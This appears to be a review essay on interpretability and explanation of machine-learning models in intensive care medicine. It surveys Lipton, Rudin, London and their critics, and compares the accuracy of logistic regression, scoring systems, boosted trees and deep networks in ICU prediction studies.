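| Ten-item severity score | Yes. Ten look-ups and a sum | Yes, if the items are familiar measurements | Yes if a standard statistical method set the points, no if a committee did | Hardly needed, since the items that scored are the reason |
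| Thousand-feature logistic regression | No, or only with great patience | Partly. Each weight has a feature, but correlated features share weight and some features are obscure | Yes, with the usual penalty on large weights | Exact contributions are available, but a short summary omits most of them |
| LSTM on raw data | No | Inputs yes, weights and memory cells no | No | All four kinds are possible, but they may not match the calculation |
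| Physician | No | No | No | Yes, in words and by comparison with past cases, but perhaps not how the decision came about |

Neither the logistic regression nor the LSTM is simulatable, but the LSTM is much further from it. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need almost three hours to compute one prediction from the logistic regression, and about 25 days without sleep to work through the LSTM for each hour of the patient's stay.

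### Lipton's four conclusions

Lipton's best-known conclusion is that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. He accepts that linear models are more algorithmically transparent and have a better record in scientific research, and he does not claim that networks are more interpretable overall. But linear models lose simulatability when they have too many inputs, and decomposability when the inputs are heavily engineered. Networks can work on raw measurements with familiar names, while linear models often need engineered inputs to compete, as they did in the 2016 study of missing data. Networks also learn internal representations that people can use to make maps and find similar patients.

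Anyone who calls a model interpretable should therefore say which definition they mean. If they mean a kind of transparency, they can show directly that the model has it. If they mean post-hoc explanation, they should state its purpose and give evidence that the explanation serves it.

Lipton also warns that transparency can conflict with better care. To win doctors' trust, developers may offer a simple model and give up accuracy that would have helped patients. For example, a hospital might choose a readable sepsis model even though an opaque one would save five more patients a year. But this example assumes that the opaque model is better, which Rudin doubts for many problems, and that doctors would act on its warnings.

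Lipton's last conclusion is that post-hoc explanations can mislead, particularly when developers design them to satisfy users. A developer who keeps whichever explanations doctors like best may unintentionally end up with ones that are plausible but misleading. Lipton compares this to university admissions, where journalists and social scientists have found that praise for "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

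### The doctor who won't accept it

Lipton's 2017 paper opened with an imaginary researcher who said that a network could give the right answer but the doctor "just won't accept that" without an explanation. Lipton replied that few researchers had asked doctors what they would not accept, what they wanted instead, or whether any prediction model could provide it. He thought policy experts were doing better, and mentioned a workshop at New York University's law school that brought together people from medicine, policing, journalism and lending. Surveys of intensive care staff have since begun to ask, but a question about "transparently" reproducing a rule does not establish which kind of transparency people want.

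Lipton is equally critical of the argument that humans cannot explain their decisions either, so nobody should expect machines to explain theirs. He points out that everyone at the conference could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they expected this to lead to a trip to California. People who deny that humans can explain themselves still ask others for reasons every day.

This is consistent with his earlier remark that human explanations may not match how people decide, because the two claims are about different things. A doctor who says that a patient's lactate is rising because a clot has cut off the blood supply to the bowel may be wrong about what first prompted the suspicion, but the statement is still a claim about the patient that a surgeon can check with a scan. Lipton argues that a linear model, though simple, does not explain what causes the outcomes it predicts, even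 if a program could turn its largest weights into sentences. He says that nearly the opposite is true of humans.

### Familiar inputs, unknown functions

Lipton's comparison of linear and deep models applies only part of his own definition of decomposability. He says that choosing between them often means trading algorithmic transparency against decomposability, because networks can use raw inputs that have a plain meaning. But his definition also requires the parameters and calculations to have a plain meaning, and the LSTM's do not. A doctor who knows that heart rate is an input still does not know what the network does with it. Rudin gives an example from image recognition, in which maps of the parts of an image a network used were almost the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

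An engineered feature can still be easy to understand. The highest heart rate of the first day is hand-designed, and any nurse understands it. Lipton's point applies better to features that combine many measurements.

Räz (2024), a philosopher, answers Lipton directly in *ML interpretability*. He asks how well people can grasp the function a model computes, meaning how its output changes with its inputs. In a linear model, the same change in an input always has the same effect. If one more unit of lactate adds 0.2 to the log odds of death for one patient, it does so for every patient, whatever the patient's other values are. In an LSTM, the effect may depend on everything else in the record. Räz accepts that people lose their overall grasp as the number of inputs grows, but says this is true of every kind of model. He also accepts that the weights can change when someone adds or removes an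 input, but he treats this as a problem for learning about the world from the model, not for understanding the model itself. That distinction supports the view that the linear model is understandable as mathematics, but a doctor usually wants to learn about the patient, so Lipton's example of the flu vaccine still matters in clinical use.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, tested the popular belief mathematically. They studied models with yes/no inputs and outputs, and asked how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a single prediction. One question is how few inputs would have to change to reverse the output. This is easy for a linear model. Suppose an alarm sounds when a patient's total is zero or more, this patient's total is 1.2, and the changes that would lower it most are worth 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4.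 Taking the largest first shows that two changes are enough. For neural networks the problem is NP-complete, which means that the running time of every known method can grow explosively with the number of inputs. Another question asks for the smallest set of the patient's values that settles the output, whatever the other values are. This is also easy for linear models, but for networks it is probably even harder than the first question.

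However, linear models lose most of their advantage when the question is how many ways of filling in a patient's missing values would set off the alarm. This question suits intensive care, where many values are missing. An exact count is intractable for both kinds of model, though a fast method can approximate it for linear ones. A follow-up, *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), found that some questions about a linear model as a whole are much harder than the same questions about one patient. The mathematical results therefore mostly support the belief that linear models are easier to interpret, but they also support Lipton's view that interpretability depends on what people ask. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition, and they studied the worst case, which may be rare in practice.

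### A vague word and a real danger

A critic could accept Lipton's whole taxonomy and still worry about black boxes. The pneumonia team feared sending home patients who needed hospital care. That danger did not depend on how "interpretable" is defined, just as people fall ill even though doctors have no agreed definition of "healthy".

In the KDnuggets essay, Lipton calls the desire for interpretability often sincere and often justified. His argument shows that the claim "this model is interpretable" may be empty, which is a reason to ask for a better claim but not to think that an opaque model is safe.

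A clear definition would not remove the danger either. The Framingham score predicts heart disease from six risk factors, and a doctor can add up the points on paper. Sontag describes a 2004 study that applied it to a large group of people in China. The score ranked their risk nearly as well as a model built on their own data. But among the 10% of men with the highest scores, it predicted that 20% would have a heart attack or die of heart disease within ten years, and only 3% did. The score is highly simulatable, but nobody could have found this error by reading it.

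The vagueness also matters less for models at either extreme, such as a ten-item score, which passes nearly every test in the table, or an LSTM, which fails nearly every test of transparency. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) similarly says that researchers have no agreed technical definitions but do not dispute the rough idea. People are more likely to disagree about the models in between, such as long logistic regressions and additive models with thousands of terms.

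### Replacing the single definition

Rudin agrees with Lipton that no definition of interpretability can suit every purpose. She thinks each field must work out its own, usually by restricting the form of the model. A designer might require the predicted risk to rise whenever lactate rises, or limit the number of inputs. She cites the finding that people can hold about seven items in mind, give or take two. However, she insists on separating interpretable models from explained ones. Lipton treats post-hoc explanation as one of two routes to interpretability, but Rudin does not count it, and would rename most such explanations "summaries of predictions". Excluding them removes much of the ambiguity, but does not settle how simple a model must be.

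Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, would settle that by experiment. Like Lipton, they trace the need for interpretability to a gap in how people state the problem. They call this gap incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty, which statisticians can measure. A model that aims to lower cholesterol is incomplete if it ignores whether patients will take the pills. Where the problem is well understood and the system has proved reliable in use, as with collision avoidance in aircraft, they think nobody needs an explanation.

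Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability broadly, as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms, and ask researchers to test it on a task. In the most convincing test, real users do real work, such as diagnosing patients, with and without the explanation, and researchers compare its benefit with that of an explanation from another person. A simpler test gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from its explanation. The simplest test uses no people and measures a stand-in such as the depth of a decision tree, which makes sense only if earlier experiments have shown that the stand-in matters. They also note that people making a bedside decision need an explanation they can absorb quickly, while a scientist may have much longer. Under this approach, a developer would have to claim something like "this display helps intensive care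 doctors catch wrong predictions within a minute". That is much easier to check than "this model is interpretable", but each such claim needs its own experiment.

Philosophers have mostly tried to clarify the concepts. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are already explainable, because a complete list of the calculations is an explanation however long it is. In their view, complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, and interpretation means turning it into one that people understand better. This makes the terms clearer, but doctors who complain about black boxes presumably don't want a list of 220,000 multiplications. Fleisher treats understanding as the basic concept and defines the others in terms of it. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, object that explaining a network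 piece by piece does not show how it works as a whole, and they think safety requires knowing that.

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, is closer to Lipton and asks which purposes opacity hinders. In medicine, he sees two main ones, ensuring that a model works on new patients and helping doctors make good decisions with it. A doctor who cannot tell whether a prediction rests on sound medical grounds will not know when to overrule it. Grote's toy explanation of a kidney failure warning in intensive care attributes 25% of the risk to advanced age, 20% to high blood pressure and 15% to high creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally clear. He doubts that very simple models can do every job, and prefers deep networks with some readable parts.

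*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on what they want to do with it. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) formally define a model as interpretable to a user if the user, given the same inputs in familiar terms, would reason their way to the same output. If this works for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable. Under this definition, the same model can be clear to an engineer and opaque to a nurse. Checking every input is usually impossible, since even a hundred yes/no inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations, so they recommend building models around a small number of concepts that people share.

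The vocabulary still differs between fields. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) call a model "interpretable" if people can follow its structure and "explainable" if they can connect its contents to existing knowledge in their field. Rudin uses the same two words for a different distinction. By the physicists' definitions, the asthma rule was interpretable as soon as the computer produced it, but became explainable only when the doctors accounted for it.

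## The case for testing over explanation, and its critics

Some researchers think the dispute over definitions matters little at the bedside. In their view, a doctor deciding whether to use a prediction needs evidence that the model works but doesn't need to know how it works. Grote calls this position reliabilism and traces it to the demand that hospitals judge models by the same standard of evidence as other treatments, including drugs that nobody fully understands.

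### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known version of this argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London infers that opaque decisions are already normal in medicine. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard dispute his overall conclusion but add examples from other writers, such as penicillin, paracetamol and electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression.

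Theories about mechanisms have also led doctors astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), who reviewed 34 publications in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quote a similar case in which doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs to prevent dangerous heart rhythms, and the drugs increased deaths from those rhythms. London fears that readable models could encourage the same kind of mistake. Someone who sees which inputs raise the predicted risk may assume that changing them will help the patient.

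A test that misses more cases leaves more patients untreated. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice", unless there is concrete assurance that another benefit makes up for the lost accuracy. This objection does not apply to simple models that perform as well as complex ones, which Rudin thinks are common.

London also asks for much more than a high AUC. In his view, developers should specify which decision a model is for, much as a drug's licence specifies which illnesses it treats. They should test the model on data from varied settings, compare it with standard care in prospective trials that measure patient outcomes, and keep auditing it afterwards. Mazza and colleagues rarely found a prospective evaluation, which suggests that few intensive care models come close to this standard.

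London does not accept the asthma story as an argument for readable models. A model that gives asthmatics with pneumonia a low risk is correct about patients who receive standard care, and a hospital could use it to find other groups who need more care than they get. Using it to decide whom to send home would be a mistake, because nobody had tested it for that decision. By this standard, the pneumonia team could not have used any of their models for that purpose, including the logistic regression they chose, because their records contained nobody treated at home. London's standard is stricter than the team's in this case, but it protects patients only if somebody notices that a model is being used for a decision it was not tested for. The team noticed because they could read a rule that one of their models had learned.

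London adds that with fuller treatment records, even a simple model would learn that asthmatics who stay out of intensive care are at high risk. That seems optimistic, because doctors presumably kept asthmatics out of intensive care when their pneumonia was mild, and those patients may also have survived unusually often.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Grote argues that researchers can often apply a drug's measured effect to patients outside the trial, whereas a model may fail even at another hospital in the same city. An aspirin tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, but a model's predictions depend on the records it receives, which vary with local equipment and habits. One model for diabetic eye disease beat specialists during development but could not grade many images from a Thai hospital with poor lighting.

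A model can fail even when the patients stay the same, as an invented example shows. Suppose doctors order a lactate test for the 10% of patients who worry them. Of these patients, 30% die, compared with 3% of the rest, so the overall death rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 3% = 5.7%. A model that predicts death using only whether doctors ordered the test will give a risk of 30% for the first group and 3% for everyone else. These risks are correct, and the AUC is about 0.73. If the hospital then starts testing everyone, the model will predict a 30% risk for every patient, though 5.7% still die, and its AUC will fall to 0.5.

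The continued auditing London calls for would catch this, so the difference between drugs and models does not refute the case for testing. But the difference does mean that one good trial cannot justify using a model everywhere and indefinitely.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that poor generalisation comes from the quality of the model and its training data, that open documentation can reveal it, and that an explainable model can fail too. The lactate model supports them up to a point, since it consists of a single question and still fails. But a doctor who could read the model would know as soon as the hospital announced the new policy that it was about to fail, while someone relying on tests would find out afterwards. In this case the surge in alarms would soon reveal the problem, but a subtler change in practice might go unnoticed for months.

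A doctor who prescribes lithium knows why she chose it for this patient, even if she does not know how it works. One writer in the review says that a doctor might withhold the drug from someone whose age or ethnicity was rare in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can compare her patient with a model's training population in the same way. This works for age and ethnicity, but less well for the hundreds of other ways an intensive care patient can be unusual, because she does not know which of them affect the model's predictions.

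### Explanations that mislead at the bedside

Supporters of testing also doubt that the available explanations do what doctors want. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to build trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation, and warn against making explanations a condition of clinical use.

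Those who favour testing over explanation worry that doctors have to fill in what an explanation leaves out. Suppose a feature attribution assigns 40% of a patient's predicted risk to lactate. The doctor may assume that the network responded to a high lactate level, as a colleague would. But it may have responded to the test being ordered at three in the morning, and the display would look the same. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanations, but fairly summarises the objection that users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for one patient, and so fall back on an intuition they have no good reason to trust.

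Babic, Gerke and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). Like Rudin, they object that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the black box, so the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the prediction. Doctors who rely on it get what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", the false impression that the explanation has helped them understand the black box. This can be worse than ignorance, because people fit explanations into stories that suit their existing beliefs and become overconfident.

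They also complain, as Lipton did of saliency maps, that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation. Suppose a network's risk score is the larger of two numbers, one based on heart rate and one on lactate. If the heart rate number is 2.0 and the lactate number is 1.9, a method that measures the effect of small changes will attribute the score entirely to heart rate. If the lactate number then rises to 2.1, the score barely moves, but the method now attributes it entirely to lactate. Both explanations are accurate in this invented case, so instability does not always mean that the method is at fault. It still makes the explanations hard to use, because a doctor who saw the two an hour apart would reasonably wonder what had happened.

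Babic and colleagues also do not expect explanations to help much in assigning responsibility after a mistake. Investigators would have only an approximation of the calculation that went wrong, and many systems combine several opaque parts, each of which would need its own explanation.

Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators focus on how a device performs in the hands of its intended users, with clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. But when they wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most AI devices as substantially equivalent to something already on the market, usually without a trial, so the evidence that was supposed to make explanations unnecessary was often missing. They also suggest letting users ask what a model would predict if some inputs were different.

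### What the critics would keep

These critics still see uses for explanations. Babic and colleagues think researchers can approximate a black box in several ways to get ideas for improving it, since they can then test those ideas. Ghassemi told a 2020 seminar, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, that explanations should help people audit and monitor models for flaws and biases. She said doctors mainly need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because of the population its training data came from.

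This concession covers much of what the pneumonia team wanted, since they were developers checking a model with doctors before anyone used it. The remaining dispute is whether a post-hoc explanation is good enough for such a check or the model itself has to be readable.

Babic and colleagues make a larger exception for rationing. If a hospital uses predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they think the hospital should use an interpretable model with rules set in advance, even if that model is somewhat less accurate. Price (2025), in *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*, similarly thinks that people need to understand decisions where procedural justice is at stake, but that many medical uses may justify giving up understanding for better performance. Intensive care involves both kinds of decision, because the same predicted risk of death can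 guide a patient's treatment or help decide who gets the last bed.

### Replies in defence of explanation

Cinà and colleagues answer seven criticisms of explainable AI and accept parts of most of them. They agree that explanations cannot replace trials, but say that a hospital can have both. Trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice. An explanation that reveals early on that a model is clinically implausible could save the cost of a trial. Explanations could also help researchers decide which patient characteristics to balance between a trial's two arms.

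Their answer to Ghassemi and colleagues depends on the type of data. A single pixel of an X-ray means nothing by itself, so a highlighted patch leaves the doctor guessing what the network recognised there. Entries in a health record have plain meanings, so a doctor who learns that a prediction rests on body mass index and glucose can judge whether that is sensible. An explanation may also show that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless when the doctor finds it worrying, which is a good reason to distrust that prediction.

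This reply is strong for tidy tables but weaker for raw ICU data, where a "lactate" column also reflects staff decisions about testing. Separate indicators for missing values would make some of these influences easier to tell apart.

Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with drugs. They compare AI instead to X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because the machines can fail in ways the operator has to control. They think AI needs similar oversight, since models can become less reliable when their inputs change, rely on accidental correlations and be biased against some groups of patients. They also argue that medical researchers should be trying to find out why treatments work, so the present lack of understanding is a poor standard for new technology.

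They are less convincing when they respond to evidence that explanations can be wrong and that people misuse them. They argue that every technology fails sometimes, and that scientists have not abandoned significance tests even though many researchers misunderstand them. But users can work around a failure only if they recognise it, and the critics object that a wrong explanation looks much like a right one.

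*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can be useful even if it does not reproduce the model's calculation. Scientists learn from idealised models that are strictly false, such as the ideal gas law, and doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached their judgement. If an explanation lets a doctor anticipate how the prediction would change with a different blood pressure, the doctor has learned something about the model. The paper also cites experiments, including one with radiologists, in which explanations improved people's decisions.

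Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring admit in a footnote that their argument has a limit, because an insincere justification is not a reliable guide to action. In their example, a manager rejects a proposal and blames the budget, but is really worried about losing influence. Lack of money would be a good reason, yet finding the money would not change the decision. The same could happen in intensive care if an explanation attributes a risk to low blood pressure when the model actually inferred it from the patient's drugs. The doctor could raise the pressure and find that the prediction did not change.

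### When a less accurate model might help more patients

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard question London's inference that an accurate system will benefit patients. Unlike a drug, which acts directly on the body, a prediction has an effect only when someone responds to it. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after watching it perform well, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. According to the studies Hatherley and colleagues cite, this happens most often when users are experts in the field, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or find that it seems opaque.

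Suppose that 100 patients develop sepsis, and that an opaque model warns of 90 cases and a readable one warns of 80. If doctors act on 60% of the opaque model's warnings and 80% of the readable model's, the opaque model leads to early treatment for 54 patients and the readable one for 64. The opaque model would lead to early treatment for more patients only if doctors acted on more than 71% of its warnings.

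Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard conclude that a less accurate but more interpretable model may sometimes produce better outcomes, and that always putting accuracy first could be a lethal prejudice too. They do not show how often this happens, which depends on how much accuracy the interpretable model gives up and how much more readily doctors act on it. The effect on doctors is hard to guess. Patients may also prefer accuracy. They cite citizens' juries whose members were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other settings.

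Their argument is stronger against people who trust a high AUC than against London. A trial that measures how patients fare while their doctors use a model includes the effects of the doctors' distrust. If the readable model saved more lives in such a trial, London would have good reason to prefer it.

They also distrust post-hoc explanations, which they say add uncertainty and leave out too much. Their argument therefore mainly supports models that are interpretable from the start, although Hatherley was more favorable to post-hoc explanations in the 2025 paper.

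### Consent, blame and disagreement

The publications that Blackman and Veerapen reviewed span six years and show neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. London is the leading figure on one side, and Luciano Floridi is on the other. Floridi would add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics, which are respecting autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and acting justly.

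Some defenders of explanation say patients cannot properly consent to treatment if nobody can tell them how the AI reached its conclusion. Blackman and Veerapen reply that patients already consent to treatment when the cause of their illness is unknown, or when doctors reached the diagnosis by ruling out other conditions. They cite estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms.

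A similar dispute concerns blame. One writer argues that a doctor who followed an unexplained prediction would have no defence in court, because the patient's injury would itself suggest that the prediction was unreasonable. Blackman and Veerapen answer that good decisions can have bad outcomes, so the question is whether the doctor reached the decision in a reasonable way. Doctors also use clinical guidelines, where about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone.

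Disagreement between doctor and model is harder to deal with. If a doctor thinks a child is stable and a colleague expects septic shock, the doctor can ask what the colleague has noticed. The doctor can't ask a black-box model, and so has no way to find out which of them has missed something. Blackman and Veerapen say the doctor should weigh the prediction along with the rest of the clinical picture. The model's test results indicate how much weight its warnings deserve on average, but this child may be an exception.

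They conclude that the arguments so far do not make explanations necessary when a clinician makes the decision, though they do count against black boxes that act alone. This conclusion assumes that clinicians keep their independence. In research that Ghassemi presented at the Schwartz Reisman Institute, experts rated advice as less reliable if they thought it came from an AI, but the advice influenced their decisions about as much as it influenced novices' decisions.

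Blackman and Veerapen also argue mathematically that requiring explainability can never raise the best achievable performance, because explainable models are a subset of all models and the best model in a subset cannot outperform the best in the whole set. This is true, but the two could perform equally well. Developers also never know which model is best, so they pick the one that looks best on limited data, and searching among fewer, simpler models can lead them to a better choice.

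### The facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as what a doctor owes a patient. But the critics of black boxes, Lipton and the supporters of testing also differ on five questions that evidence could help to answer:

- Rudin expects readable models to match opaque ones on most tables of data, while London expects simplicity to cost accuracy in some cases and Lipton doubts that the simpler model is always easier to understand.
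- Critics of black boxes fear that networks learn how staff treat patients instead of how ill the patients are, while London thinks such patterns do no harm if people use a model only for decisions on which it has proved accurate.
- Rudin, Babic and Ghassemi doubt that post-hoc explanations report what a model relied on, Lipton wants evidence for each method, and Cinà expects the methods to improve.
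- Defenders of explanations believe that they help doctors follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones, while Ghassemi and Babic expect them to make doctors overconfident.
- Supporters of testing believe that trials and continued monitoring can find dangerous errors in time, while Caruana and Rudin think that some errors will stay hidden unless people can read the model.

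## Are simpler models as accurate and easier to understand?

Results from intensive care partly support both Rudin, who expects readable models to be as accurate as complex ones, and London, who expects some loss of accuracy. The results vary with what the model predicts and with which models count as simple. Boosted trees often do as well as deep networks, but a model made of a hundred trees is also too complex to read, so their accuracy lends little support to Rudin's view. Her view depends on whether short scores, additive models or linear formulas are as accurate.

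### Predicting death

*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita, 2026) compared several kinds of model on 31,142 adults who had spent at least 48 hours in intensive care at a Boston hospital. The models used measurements from those 48 hours to predict who would die before leaving hospital. They were trained on patients from 2008 to 2016. On patients from 2020 to 2022, boosted trees had an AUC of 0.903. A graph network, a deep network that treats each measurement as a link between a patient and a variable, had 0.896. GRU-D, a recurrent network that lets old measurements fade, had 0.892, and logistic regression had 0.887. If each model compared 1,000 pairs of patients, one who died and one who lived, the trees would give the higher risk to the patient who died in about 16 more pairs than logistic regression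 would.

The linear model did much worse when the models were tested, without retraining, on 54,696 stays at 205 other American hospitals. Logistic regression had an AUC of only 0.73, compared with about 0.82 for the trees and 0.81 for the graph network. A hospital adopting a model from Boston would therefore have had a strong reason to prefer the opaque ones, even though a comparison on Boston patients showed almost none.

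Uddin and colleagues were also correcting their own earlier study, in which the graph network had seemed far better than the other models. The network's inputs had included the total length of the stay, which is unknown until the patient leaves. The logistic regression had also been weak, with an AUC of 0.769, because it lumped together statistics from different variables. Papers in which a deep network far outperforms logistic regression deserve a check of how carefully the logistic regression was built.

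How the data was presented to the network mattered more than the type of model. When the team labelled each number with the variable it came from and scaled each variable separately, the network's AUC rose from 0.846 to 0.896 in the latest Boston patients and from 0.699 to 0.809 in the other hospitals. A version with about a quarter as many weights did just as well.

But the logistic regression in this comparison was not simple. It used six summaries of each of 42 variables, plus age and sex, for a total of 254 inputs, not counting the missingness indicators.

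### Scores that fit on a page

Rudin's group tried to do better with a real points score. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, describe a program called GroupFasterRisk, which cuts each measurement into ranges and searches for a whole number of points for each range. The user limits how many measurements the score may include. The risk of death is then

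risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(points + offset) / m))

The program chooses the divisor m along with the points. Suppose the best weights for two findings are 0.31 and 0.52. Rounding them to whole numbers gives 0 and 1, which drops the first finding and nearly doubles the weight of the second. With m = 10, the program can assign 3 and 5 points, which equal 0.3 and 0.5 when divided by 10. In one of the published scores, being over 80 adds 13 points and being on a ventilator adds 9. A total of 50 points means a 12.7% risk of death, and 67 points means 50%.

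Zhu and colleagues built the scores from the first day's records of 30,238 patients in Boston and tested them on roughly 100,000 patients at other American hospitals. With 10 variables, the AUC was 0.844, compared with 0.805 for OASIS, an established score that also uses 10. With 15, it was 0.859, compared with 0.844 for SAPS II, which uses 17. Using 40 variables raised the AUC by only another 0.005. APACHE IVa, a standard American score with 142 variables, had a slightly higher AUC of 0.873.

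Zhu and colleagues also compared the scores with opaque models on the Boston patients. Random forests had the highest AUC, but they used around a million parameters, while the scores used at most 82. Zhu and colleagues call the accuracy comparable. They did not test a deep network, so it remains unclear from this comparison whether the scores are as accurate as deep learning.

Comparing across studies can't fill this gap. The 15-variable score reached 0.859 and the graph network 0.809 on the same multi-hospital database, but the two teams selected different patients from it. APACHE IVa scored 0.873 on Zhu's patients and 0.788 on Uddin's, presumably mainly because Uddin's team excluded everyone who died or left intensive care within two days, and it is harder to tell who will die among those who remain.

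APACHE IVa allows a rough comparison, though. Averaged over five training runs, Uddin's graph network and boosted trees both did 0.037 better than APACHE IVa, while Zhu's 40-variable score did 0.009 worse. This suggests that more readable models may be somewhat less accurate, but Uddin's models used 48 hours of measurements and APACHE IVa used 24, so the extra day may explain much of the difference.

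### Predicting the next few hours

Deep networks do better when predicting events that will happen soon. In *Interpretable Additive Recurrent Neural Networks For Multivariate Clinical Time Series*, Rahman, Chang and Rubin (2021) used six hours of measurements to predict whether a patient would soon need treatment for unstable circulation, such as a blood transfusion or drugs to raise blood pressure. GRU-D, a deep network, had an AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.848 for boosted trees and 0.797 for logistic regression. When they predicted death among 4,000 other patients, the AUCs ranged from 0.834 to 0.855, and they saw no real difference between the models.

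Their explanation is that staff decide on these treatments by watching trends, such as a falling pressure and a rising pulse, which a recurrent network can follow. Death in hospital may come weeks after the first two days, and the small ups and downs of those days do little to predict it. This is plausible, but the comparison slightly favoured the networks, because the trees and the logistic regression got the highest, lowest, average, first and last values and the variance, but no slope. On the other hand, the team kept the rival networks small to match their own.

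The largest recent comparison shows a similar pattern. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 79 million parameters on the records of 127,332 intensive care patients in Massachusetts. The model estimates the risk of an event by generating 50 possible continuations of a patient's record and taking the share in which the event occurs. If blood pressure drops too low in 10 of the 50, the predicted risk is 20%.

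Lyu and colleagues tested the transformer on 19 outcomes, most of them within the next day, and found a mean AUC of 0.836. This was almost the same as the 0.834 reached by the best of 144 conventional set-ups, which used boosted trees on tables of summaries. The transformer was better at predicting events that change care within a day, but worse at predicting death and weaning from oxygen. It was not trained specifically for the 19 outcomes, which is convenient for a hospital that wants many predictions from one model.

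| Study | Target and test patients | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Best deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uddin and colleagues | Death after 48 hours, Boston, 2020–2022 | 0.887 | 0.903 | 0.896 |
| Uddin and colleagues | The same, 205 other hospitals | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Death, 4,000 patients | 0.834 | 0.844 | 0.855 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Treatment for unstable circulation | 0.797 | 0.848 | 0.862 |
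| Lyu and colleagues | Mean of 19 outcomes, Massachusetts | not reported here | 0.834 | 0.836 |

In these tests, deep networks score at most about 0.015 higher than boosted trees, and sometimes lower. They score 0.01 to 0.08 higher than logistic regression. Lyu and colleagues cite a benchmark on five intensive care databases in which the choice of dataset, patients and data preparation often affected performance more than the choice of model, which is similar to what Uddin's team found.

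### What 1,040 features do to a linear model

Lipton's point about engineered inputs is easiest to judge from *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*. Lipton, Kale and Wetzel used the same stays, 13 variables and 128 diagnoses as the 2015 Los Angeles study, and added an indicator of whether each variable was missing in each hour.

The main measure reported is micro AUC, which pools every combination of patient and diagnosis into one ranking. A model that ignores the patient and ranks common diagnoses above rare ones scores 0.713, so the baseline is higher than the usual 0.5. The LSTM with indicators reached 0.873. Logistic regression reached 0.824 with 936 raw inputs and 0.847 with 1,040 hand-designed features. An ordinary neural network with the same hand-designed features reached 0.867, close to the LSTM.

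Calculating the AUC for each diagnosis and then averaging, so that guessing scores 0.5, gives 0.825 for the LSTM and 0.775 for the best-equipped logistic regression. A doctor might not notice the difference, since on average about 1.22 of the LSTM's ten highest-ranked diagnoses were right, compared with 1.17 for logistic regression. The AUCs for single diagnoses are unreliable because the test set had only about a thousand stays, with probably around five cases of each of the rarest diagnoses.

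The 1,040 features summarize 13 variables over the whole stay and three parts of it. For each variable and period, 12 features describe the measurements, for example by their maximum, median or slope, which gives 12 × 13 × 4 = 624 features. Another 8 describe when the variable was missing, which adds 8 × 13 × 4 = 416. Each feature is easy to explain, but the weights are harder to interpret.

Three of the summaries are the first reading, the last reading and the difference between them. Suppose the log odds of a diagnosis rise by 0.3 for each unit that the heart rate increases between the first and last reading. The model could put a weight of 0.3 on the difference and nothing on the other two. It would make identical predictions with 0.3 on the last reading, −0.3 on the first and nothing on the difference. If the features share a scale, the usual penalty on large weights leads to 0.2 on the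 difference, 0.1 on the last reading and −0.1 on the first. A doctor who looked up the weight on the difference would then underestimate the effect of a rising heart rate by a third. The real model can also spread this effect over the weights for a slope, a maximum and three more time windows.

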